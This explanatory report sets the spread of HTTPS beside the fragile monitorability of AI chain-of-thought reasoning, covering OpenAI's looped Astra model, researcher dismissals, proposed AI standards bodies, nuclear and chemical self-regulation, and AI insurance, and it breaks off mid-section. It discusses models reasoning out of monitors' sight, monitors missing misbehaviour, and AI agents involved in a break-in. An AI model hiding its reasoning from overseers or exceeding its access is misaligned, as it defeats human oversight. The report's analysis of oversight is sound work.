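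Mozilla measures how many of the pages that Firefox users load are encrypted.

| Date | Share of page loads over HTTPS | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | About 40% | Let's Encrypt had just opened |
| End of 2016 | 46% | Free certificates had been available for a year |
| End of 2017 | 67% | Browsers warned about password pages, then about other forms |
| End of 2018 | 77% | Chrome warned about every unencrypted page |
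| February 2020 | 81% | No major change |

Google's figures for Chrome are higher, at 95% to 99% around 2020. Both sets of figures count page loads, so they mostly reflect popular sites rather than the many small ones.

The search bonus probably mattered least, because 16 months after Google introduced it most page loads were still unencrypted. Growth was fastest in 2017, when certificates were already free and the first warnings appeared. The figures don't show how much of that growth came from free certificates, from the warnings, or from many hosting companies switching on HTTPS for all their customers. But the order of events seems important, because Chrome labelled every unencrypted page only after about two thirds of page loads were encrypted. If it had done so in 2014, people would have seen the warning on most pages they visited and soon learned to ignore it.

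### Why websites complied

Browser makers acted as gatekeepers, which are private actors that can enforce a standard because others must go through them to reach a market. A website can't reach its visitors without a browser.

A simple rule describes the site owner's choice. Write *c* for the cost of complying, *q* for the chance that someone detects a failure to comply, and *F* for what the owner then loses. Complying pays if

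*c* < *q* × *F*.

A hypothetical online shop with sales of $30,000 a year might have paid $300 a year in 2014 for a certificate and the work of installing it. Browsers showed no warning on unencrypted sites then, so *F* was close to zero and the shop had no financial reason to encrypt. By 2018, encrypting took perhaps $10 of someone's time. The browser checked every visit, so *q* was practically 1, and a warning that put off 1% of buyers would have cost the shop $300 a year in sales.

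This mechanism can also bind a large company that objects. Certificate authorities have to follow the browser makers' rules, and in 2017 Google's engineers concluded that Symantec, one of the biggest authorities, had failed to supervise partners who issued certificates in its name. Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec called the accusations exaggerated, but a certificate that Chrome rejects is almost useless. Within months, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor for about $950 million and a minority stake in the buyer.

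States played a small part. In 2015 the US government ordered its agencies to encrypt their public websites, but no general law required private sites to do the same. Nobody had to persuade Google to act as gatekeeper, because its business depends on people trusting the web, and encryption stops internet providers from inserting their own advertisements into pages.

HTTPS, the web encryption standard, secures only what a browser can check. It stops eavesdroppers from reading what a user and a site send each other, but it doesn't show that the site is honest. By late 2018, about half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords, also used HTTPS.

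### Why researchers want readable reasoning

Since late 2024 the leading AI models have worked through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another AI system read these steps and flag signs that the model intends to do something it shouldn't. Investigators relied heavily on chains of thought to work out what OpenAI's agents had done during the Hugging Face break-in.

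In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper about preserving the ability to monitor AI models by reading their reasoning. The paper attributes this ability partly to the design of the Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer passes information upward through a stack of layers and then writes a token, a small piece of text. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the tokens already written, so a long sequence of reasoning steps must pass through the text, which works as the model's memory. The text is usually readable because models first learn from human writing.

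Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because ordinary commercial decisions could end it:

- **More training on results.** A model rewarded only for right answers has no particular reason to keep its notes in clear English.
- **Training on the notes themselves.** If a developer rewards reasoning that is short or looks inoffensive, the notes may become a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer.
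- **Indirect pressure.** Training the final answers to please people can change the reasoning as well, because the same network produces both.
- **New designs.** Some experimental models do more of their reasoning inside the network and may not need to write anything down.

The paper recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability (how well an observer can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning), publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. These recommendations are mild, because a developer could follow them and still adopt a design with unreadable reasoning, as long as it had considered monitorability and documented its decision.

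Korbak and colleagues deliberately kept their recommendations mild, partly because they thought that some ways of training a model's reasoning might make the model much safer, and that a strict commitment not to train the reasoning could rule those out. They also warned that a chain of thought can look harmless when the model is not, since it doesn't include all of the model's reasoning.

### What OpenAI changed in Astra

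On 1 September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, or looping. A looped model sends information through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a 100-layer model, looped twice, that might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer one while needing less memory. More of the reasoning then happens between tokens, where nobody can read it.

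OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write down incriminating information. In an independent test reported by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If the next best model solved 20% of such tasks that way, Astra would have solved about 68%.

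People disagree about how much of this is due to looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused" and said that the number of steps Astra takes before each token was within a factor of two of the number for GPT-4, a 2023 model. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after the release, he blames other changes: models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise; they are getting better at controlling their own reasoning; and they can do more without writing it out. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the joint paper who had since joined OpenAI, also attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than to the design.

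If Pachocki and Korbak are right, a ban on looping would slow the loss of readable reasoning but wouldn't stop it. Looping still poses risks, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because rivals could copy the technique and take it further. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

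OpenAI defends the release on the grounds that Astra behaves better than the previous model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags indicate better behaviour if the monitors work equally well on both models. But OpenAI had just reported that Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the drop may come from misbehaviour the monitors missed.

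### The leak and the three dismissals

The dispute inside OpenAI began before the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes how staff at several AI companies spent the summer discussing more opaque designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Mikita Balesni, the joint paper's other lead author and by then also at OpenAI, posted it in an internal channel that included Pachocki. In August, Balesni and colleagues wrote their own version, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's notes from people. Balesni discussed it with a senior executive and a board member.

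A few weeks after The Information's story, OpenAI began investigating who had leaked the design. Around the start of October it dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who also co-wrote the joint paper. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three dismissed researchers deny sharing company secrets with anyone outside.

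The researchers also say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. It told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR during its investigation of the break-in, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for that work. It told Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. It dismissed Wang for opening an executive's email, which she says she did by mistake and reported within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

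On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has not published its evidence.

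According to Astral Codex Ten, the accusations of leaking are apparently false, and OpenAI probably punished people who happened to be close to the problem. That is possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Nobody outside the company knows who the source was, and a company can dismiss someone for good reasons that it doesn't want to discuss. Even so, the explanations are hard to reconcile, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups.

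The order of events is discouraging for the norm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI went ahead with the release two days after the story. The people known to have lost something are three employees who had argued for the norm.

### Why readable reasoning is harder to enforce

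OpenAI's leaders and the researchers they dismissed agree that keeping AI reasoning monitorable needs an industry-wide commitment. But almost everything that helped HTTPS works against readable reasoning.

Let's Encrypt made compliance free, whereas a developer that insists on readable reasoning may have to give up a large saving. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The reduction may not carry over to the largest models, and OpenAI says it has limited its use of looping. But many business customers complain about the price of AI, so even part of the saving would be tempting. An opaque design also makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by training on its reasoning.

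Compliance is also difficult to check. A browser can immediately detect whether a connection is encrypted, but outsiders usually can't see how a frontier model is built. Even METR's employee-level access at Anthropic excludes the models' architecture, so METR couldn't confirm that the company had kept a promise about it.

The reasoning might be easier to check than the design. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easy-to-apply measures. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the written steps contain what a person would need to reach the same answer. Any capable language model can score both from a standard prompt. OpenAI published its own tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) and later released them for others to use.

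But somebody has to give the scorer the real chain of thought, and OpenAI has hidden it from users since its first reasoning model. Pachocki explains that this was mainly to protect it, because if customers could read the chain of thought, the company would come under pressure to train it to be presentable. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger and made no recommendation about publishing chains of thought. Showing them to evaluators but not to the public would avoid most of that pressure, provided the evaluators could choose which samples to read.

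A high score is also less conclusive than a valid certificate. If a gatekeeper punished low scores, developers would have a reason to train for high ones, and a model's reasoning could come to look neat and complete while revealing less about how the model works. A sensible standard would therefore have to cover training as well as scores, and training is even harder for outsiders to inspect.

The rule for website owners shows how much the chance of detection matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque design saves a developer $2 billion a year and outsiders have a 20% chance of proving that the developer uses it. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to remove the financial incentive. If better access raised the chance of detection to 80%, the penalty would only have to exceed $2.5 billion, which is still more than 800 times the largest fine in New York's frontier AI law.

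In November, Pachocki proposed a limit that might be easier to measure. According to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, companies would agree not to pass common thresholds until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. One threshold would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

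perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models score lower. Pachocki had noted in September that as this basic training improves, models become much smarter without writing anything down, so a minimum perplexity would probably limit how much unwritten reasoning they can do.

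Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but an evaluator would need the model's probabilities and text that the developer had not trained on. Companies also divide text into pieces of different sizes, so the evaluator would have to convert the scores to a common unit. Pachocki gave no figure for the limit and no starting date. Altman endorsed the idea, but no other company is publicly known to have agreed to it.

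### Who checks the other AI standards

Companies, governments and standards organisations have produced several other AI standards, but most give reluctant developers little reason to comply.

| Standard | Who checks | What a company loses by not complying |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, for comparison | Every browser, on every visit | Visitors, who see a warning |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification firms that the company pays | The certificate, and customers who insist on it |
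| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Nobody outside the company | Perhaps some standing among its peers |
| White House accord of September 2026 | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | Perhaps the administration's goodwill |
| Hassabis's standards body, at first | The body, if the company submits its model | Prestige |
| Hassabis's standards body, later | The body, working with federal agencies | Access to the American market |

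ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the organisation reviews them. A company can have a well-documented process and still choose to build an opaque model. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, so a frontier developer can meet the standard, but the standard doesn't test whether a particular model is safe. Unlike a browser's check of a website, certification also takes skilled people. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* describes a new centre in Eswatini that plans to use the standard but can't offer certificates until it has validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

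**The Frontier Model Forum**, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance on safety practices. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains why readable reasoning is useful. Such guidance gives companies a shared vocabulary, and a later standard could borrow from it. But the members that the Forum would have to discipline also fund it.

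The **White House accord** now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a failure, but the White House announced no penalty for missing one.

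### Hassabis's proposal and the industry's version

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a stronger arrangement in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes an American standards body that would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would look for dangerous abilities and signs of deception, and check that models produce readable text that lets people understand their reasoning. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

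Unlike the readable-reasoning norm, that second stage has an expert checker and a penalty no developer could ignore. But the state would impose that penalty. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that access to the American market is the only reason Hassabis gives for foreign companies to comply, and a private body can't close that market on its own authority.

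Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business. It has that power because federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

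Companies are now planning a version without the government. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator but dropped the effort after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang objected publicly, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn that relays The Information's reporting. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

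Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out their earlier safety promises. In late September its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or who would have to join. They didn't expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments.

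Accrediting auditors could be useful even without a penalty, because customers and insurers could rely on one recognised standard. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to newcomers, particularly developers of open models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. The authority's usefulness will depend on whether it can publish a finding that one of its three founders dislikes. A voluntary authority would also lack the power FINRA has to expel a broker from the business, since OpenAI could leave and keep selling its models.

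The Dumfries House Principles for AI are a still weaker standard. King Charles III launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from most of the leading American AI companies present. The principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but they are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The king may be able to bring executives together, but it is hard to see how anyone would tell whether a company was following the principles.

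### Measurement as a source of leverage

Better measurement might reduce the need for a powerful enforcer. Oversight is sometimes weak because nobody can observe the problem well enough to act on it, or because acting costs too much, though people often blame a lack of political will. Engineers can make problems easier to observe and cheaper to act on without winning a political argument.

Methane is the clearest example from climate policy. Oil and gas sites leaked large amounts of this invisible gas for decades. Infrared cameras and satellites can now trace a leak to a particular site, which makes its operator much easier to embarrass. The European Union's 2024 rules extending methane monitoring to imported oil and gas would have been hard to enforce without such tools. Similarly, regulators could set fuel economy standards for cars because they could repeat the same test on every model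 using a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitates road resistance.

Public health investigators can use genetic sequencing of bacteria to link illnesses in different places to one contaminated food and recall only that product. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used testing to see where the virus was spreading and how fast.

Falling costs can do even more than measurement to spread a technology. Subsidised milk depots helped create a market for pasteurised milk, which later became the cheap default. Solar power is now cheap enough that many buyers choose it without caring about the climate. Let's Encrypt is similar, since most website owners who use it probably never formed an opinion on surveillance.

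For AI, the equivalent would be public scores for deception or for readable reasoning that customers could compare. Developers already advertise their capability rankings, so they might compete on these scores too. Careful evaluation would have to take much less staff time, since METR has often spent months of it on one set of tests. Secure computing systems could also let an auditor run an agreed test on a model without being able to copy it, which would weaken the argument that outside checks endanger trade secrets.

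The argument is persuasive about what measurement makes possible, but most of its examples relied on government action. Legislators wrote the fuel economy standards, health authorities order recalls, and governments eventually made pasteurisation compulsory in many places and subsidised solar power for years before it could compete. If law doesn't bind AI developers, someone still has to refuse to deal with companies that score badly for a good measurement to have an effect. OpenAI measured the decline in Astra's monitorability, published it and released the model anyway. The company Gizmodo quotes as refusing to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" did not define the limit.

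### Who could be the gatekeeper for frontier AI

The closest counterpart to a browser may be the online marketplaces through which Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to many companies' models. A marketplace could show an independent monitorability score beside each model, or a warning if the developer had not let anyone measure it. That would cost little, and a business choosing a model to run its accounts might well take notice. But frontier developers also sell directly to customers, and a marketplace has no influence over models that a company uses only internally.

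The same three companies could do more as suppliers of computing if they refused to rent large clusters to developers that won't submit to outside tests. But they have the same incentive Microsoft had in 2023 to keep developers training, and Google would be policing its competitors. Existing contracts may also not allow them to add this condition. Nvidia could ration chips, but Huang opposes both new AI rules and a slowdown.

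Large customers want cheaper models, which favours looping, but they also want to know why an AI agent moved money or deleted a file. A bank that has to explain such actions to its auditors might pay extra for reasoning it can inspect. Insurers could ask for the same before they cover a company's AI agents. Researchers could also refuse to build opaque designs, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that an agreement between staff at two companies could become a standard for the rest of the industry.

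Each of these actors would have an easier job if developers had to give up less efficiency to keep reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues suggested research into hybrid designs that do some reasoning internally but keep enough of it visible to monitor, and Pachocki hopes to combine reading the text with directly monitoring activity inside the network. If one of these approaches were nearly as efficient as opaque designs, a marketplace's warning label might be enough to make developers use it. At present, a gatekeeper would be asking a developer to give up a large gain in efficiency, mostly for other people's benefit.

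## Nuclear operators, chemical makers and insurers: when an industry polices itself

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body through which rivals would set their own safety rules, without government backing. American nuclear operators did something similar in 1979 when they set up their own inspectorate, which became the standard example of self-regulation that works. Chemical makers started their own programme ten years later, but it probably did little to cut members' pollution in its early years.

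### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident released little radiation but turned many Americans against every nuclear plant, whoever ran it. President Jimmy Carter's panel on the accident recommended a new industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The utilities fund it, and their executives sit on its board.

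INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some inspectors are INPO staff and others are on loan from rival plants, so they know where operators cut corners. They watch people work and look for weaknesses even where the plant obeys every federal rule. The team then briefs the company's chief executive and grades the plant, with 1 being the best. Operators help develop the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

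INPO doesn't publish the grades, but other operators find out how a plant has done. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly conference where the chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst. Executives whose plants rank near the bottom have their results shown in front of their peers.

A bad grade can also cost money. In slides from a talk at Stanford's CISAC, James Ellis, INPO's former chief, listed insurance rates among the things that hold plants to account. Devanney, a blogger hostile to the federal regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal rules require reactors to carry insurance, so although membership is voluntary, plants have little choice about joining.

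American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. This measures reliability, which overlaps with safety because many unplanned shutdowns begin with a fault. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and stronger companies bought weaker plants in the 1990s. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, though such accidents are so rare that a clean record proves little. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that both INPO and the government's inspectors had missed. Acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure.

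In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation" and considers it a surprising success. The title refers to his explanation that, after Three Mile Island, each company believed the worst operator in the country could put it out of business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, gives the same motive in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

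Rees also gave a good deal of credit to the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the best-known case, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. Early the next year INPO's president told the owner's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO could embarrass the executives, but the NRC's shutdown had already cut off the plant's income.

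### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

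The programme had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no specific targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, and nobody else had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

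*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked by comparing members with the rest of the industry. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

American law already required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used the 246 chemicals that stayed on the reporting list throughout the study period and weighted each by how dangerous it was. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction. This way, a company didn't score badly merely for being large or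 in a polluting line of business.

Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. From 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, which over six years would add up to about a third of a typical company's distance from the average (about 0.8 points).

That result is uncertain because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself before and after it joined or left. But few companies did either during the period, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

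A second comparison, of total emissions, was more robust. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. The difference remained significant in the stricter test.

Several explanations fit these numbers. Companies may have joined for the reputation and then made less effort, since outsiders could no longer easily tell clean companies from dirty ones. Or members may have reported their emissions more honestly, or already made the cheapest cuts. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it, in which case it did some good, though not among its members. The study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse, but fairly strong evidence that it didn't make them improve faster than other companies.

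The association later toughened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes and added a compulsory security scheme with outside verification, according to its spokesman in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a government report credited the study with contributing directly to the reform. By then he had concluded that successful schemes usually get their force from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and use outsiders to check compliance.

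### Would INPO work without the regulator?

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 27, by one NRC count | About 180 |
| Who checks | Visiting teams that include rivals' staff | Each company checks itself |
| Penalties | Low rank before peers; dearer insurance; a report to the NRC | Expulsion, never used |
| Another company's accident | Could close the whole industry | Harms the industry's reputation |
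| Competition between members | Weak, since most were local monopolies | Normal |

Government regulators oversaw both industries. The Environmental Protection Agency could fine chemical companies throughout the period, yet Responsible Care had little visible effect on its members. So the threat of state action, which critics of private schemes think explains most of their success, isn't enough by itself. The threat was more useful to INPO because the NRC could close individual plants, and INPO could tell the NRC which plants had problems. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

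Two referrals in about 20 years could mean that INPO rarely needed the regulator, or that members gave way because they knew a referral was possible. INPO has never operated without the NRC, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

Some of INPO's methods would clearly survive. Engineers would still learn from visiting each other's plants, and chief executives would still hate being ranked last. But the state also supported INPO in less obvious ways. Utilities could share their mistakes freely because most of them were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, and state commissions usually let them charge customers for improvements.

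Even the shared fate came partly from law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, every reactor owner must help pay for a serious accident at anyone's reactor. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the utilities founded INPO. That seems doubtful, because in 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, and utilities had much more to lose if the public or Congress turned against nuclear power. Today the maximum is about $160 million, so shared liability would be a stronger motive now.

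My best guess from this evidence is that INPO without the NRC would probably have helped willing operators a lot and done little about the worst ones. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, seems to have agreed. When the commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, Reilly said it would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

One older case points the other way. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, where banks settled payments, examined members when rumours spread about them. It published its findings and expelled banks that failed the examination, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Expulsion hurt because a bank needed the clearing house to do business.

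AI developers have no shared clearing house, and unlike nuclear operators, they compete hard and guard their methods. One developer's scandal can bring customers to another, as OpenAI's Pentagon contract did for Anthropic. A catastrophe might well bring down the whole industry, but companies can't count on fear of one to produce a body like INPO beforehand, since the utilities founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident. Newcomers are also a problem. INPO still has had little contact with some companies that design new reactors, many of them very small ones, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

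### Fifty older ways to say no

Two industries are a small sample, but Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms that let someone refuse, check or delay a decision in their October 2026 paper on who can stop an AI company. They include the football referee, quarantine, the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and a rule in the Talmud that the accused goes free if the guilty verdict is unanimous.

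They tagged each mechanism by the question it helps to answer. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can say no, thirteen concern who outside it can check, and ten concern whether checking can keep up with the work. Eight apply to everything, and five concern why the answers should be public. They ranked the mechanisms by how well known they thought each one was.

Their main finding is that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. If true, this is encouraging for anyone who wants to influence AI without a law or a treaty, because a single company could start one. But the table doesn't record how each mechanism began or whether it worked, so readers can't check the claim. Some entries don't fit it. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed together to admit missile inspectors, and bank regulators from many countries negotiated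 the modern capital ratio. INPO and Responsible Care, which aren't on the list, didn't begin with one company either.

The list also has a selection problem, because people remember the mechanisms that lasted. Suppose single parties adopted 1,000 rules and 5% survived, while groups negotiated 20 agreements and half survived. A historian would find 50 rules and ten agreements, and could report that 83% of the surviving mechanisms began with one party, even though an agreement was ten times as likely to last. These numbers are invented, but the list is consistent with numbers like them.

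Rosenbacke and colleagues include failures, such as Enron's auditor and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose regulator let Boeing do much of the checking. They call the examples illustrations rather than evidence that the mechanisms would work for AI. Three of the researchers disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends. A company could use the examples for ideas about what to try first, but it can't use them to judge how likely a rule is to spread.

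### Insurers pull back from AI

INPO's grades matter partly because an insurer uses them. Insurers have often acted as private regulators. For example, fire insurers founded the body that writes America's main fire codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests. An insurer can also have a better reason than its customers to prevent harm. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house.

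Most large insurers have so far chosen to avoid AI risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W.R. Berkley wanted to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions that year, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among those filing, though AIG said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. A lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes told Carrier Management (2026) in July that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure".

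A few insurers offer cover instead, sometimes on conditions:

| Insurer | What it offers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if a model performs worse than an agreed level | Up to $50 million |
| Armilla | Covers AI errors and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Covers AI agents | Up to $50 million; the agent must pass AIUC's own standard, with outside tests every quarter |
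| Beazley | Includes AI in its underwriting | Customers must answer questions about how they govern AI |
| Cowbell | Covers small firms whose agents exceed their authority, from January 2027 | Details in National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* |

AIUC's policy comes closest to the nuclear arrangement, since a customer has to pass repeated inspections to stay insured. The voice company ElevenLabs has bought a policy. Nearly all of this cover is for businesses that use AI, or for smaller developers. It could influence a frontier developer if enough customers refused to buy a model they couldn't insure, but it gives insurers no influence over what the developer trains or uses internally.

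Cyber insurance also has a discouraging record. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and rarely enforced their security requirements. Insurers may also have helped to finance the attackers by paying ransoms for their customers.

### How the developers insure themselves

Frontier developers hold ordinary corporate insurance, but their coverage is small compared with the claims they could face. OpenAI had about $300 million of coverage for new AI risks in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors was $1.5 billion, five times that amount, and Anthropic paid part of it from its own money. Both companies have considered insuring themselves, for example through a subsidiary that holds money for claims. Self-insurance spreads the cost over time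 but involves no outside insurer who might demand better safeguards.

The companies would apparently buy more insurance if they could. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that cover worth billions of dollars "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers test models before they sell a policy, which amounts to a modest outside audit. But a company with Anthropic's $131 billion in cash doesn't need a $50 million policy, and could walk away from an insurer that asked for too much.

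Developers also pass risk on to their customers. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the previous 12 months' fees, although it covers customers against copyright claims. Someone who has no contract but is harmed by an AI agent, as Hugging Face was, can still sue. The victim's own cyber policy may well pay in that case, but the policy of the company that ran the agent may not, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026).

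### Why a premium can't price a catastrophe

An insurer sets a premium by estimating what it will have to pay. Write *p* for the yearly chance of an accident, *L* for the harm it does and *K* for the most the policy will pay. Before costs and profit, the premium is roughly

*p* × min(*L*, *K*),

where min(*L*, *K*) is whichever is smaller.

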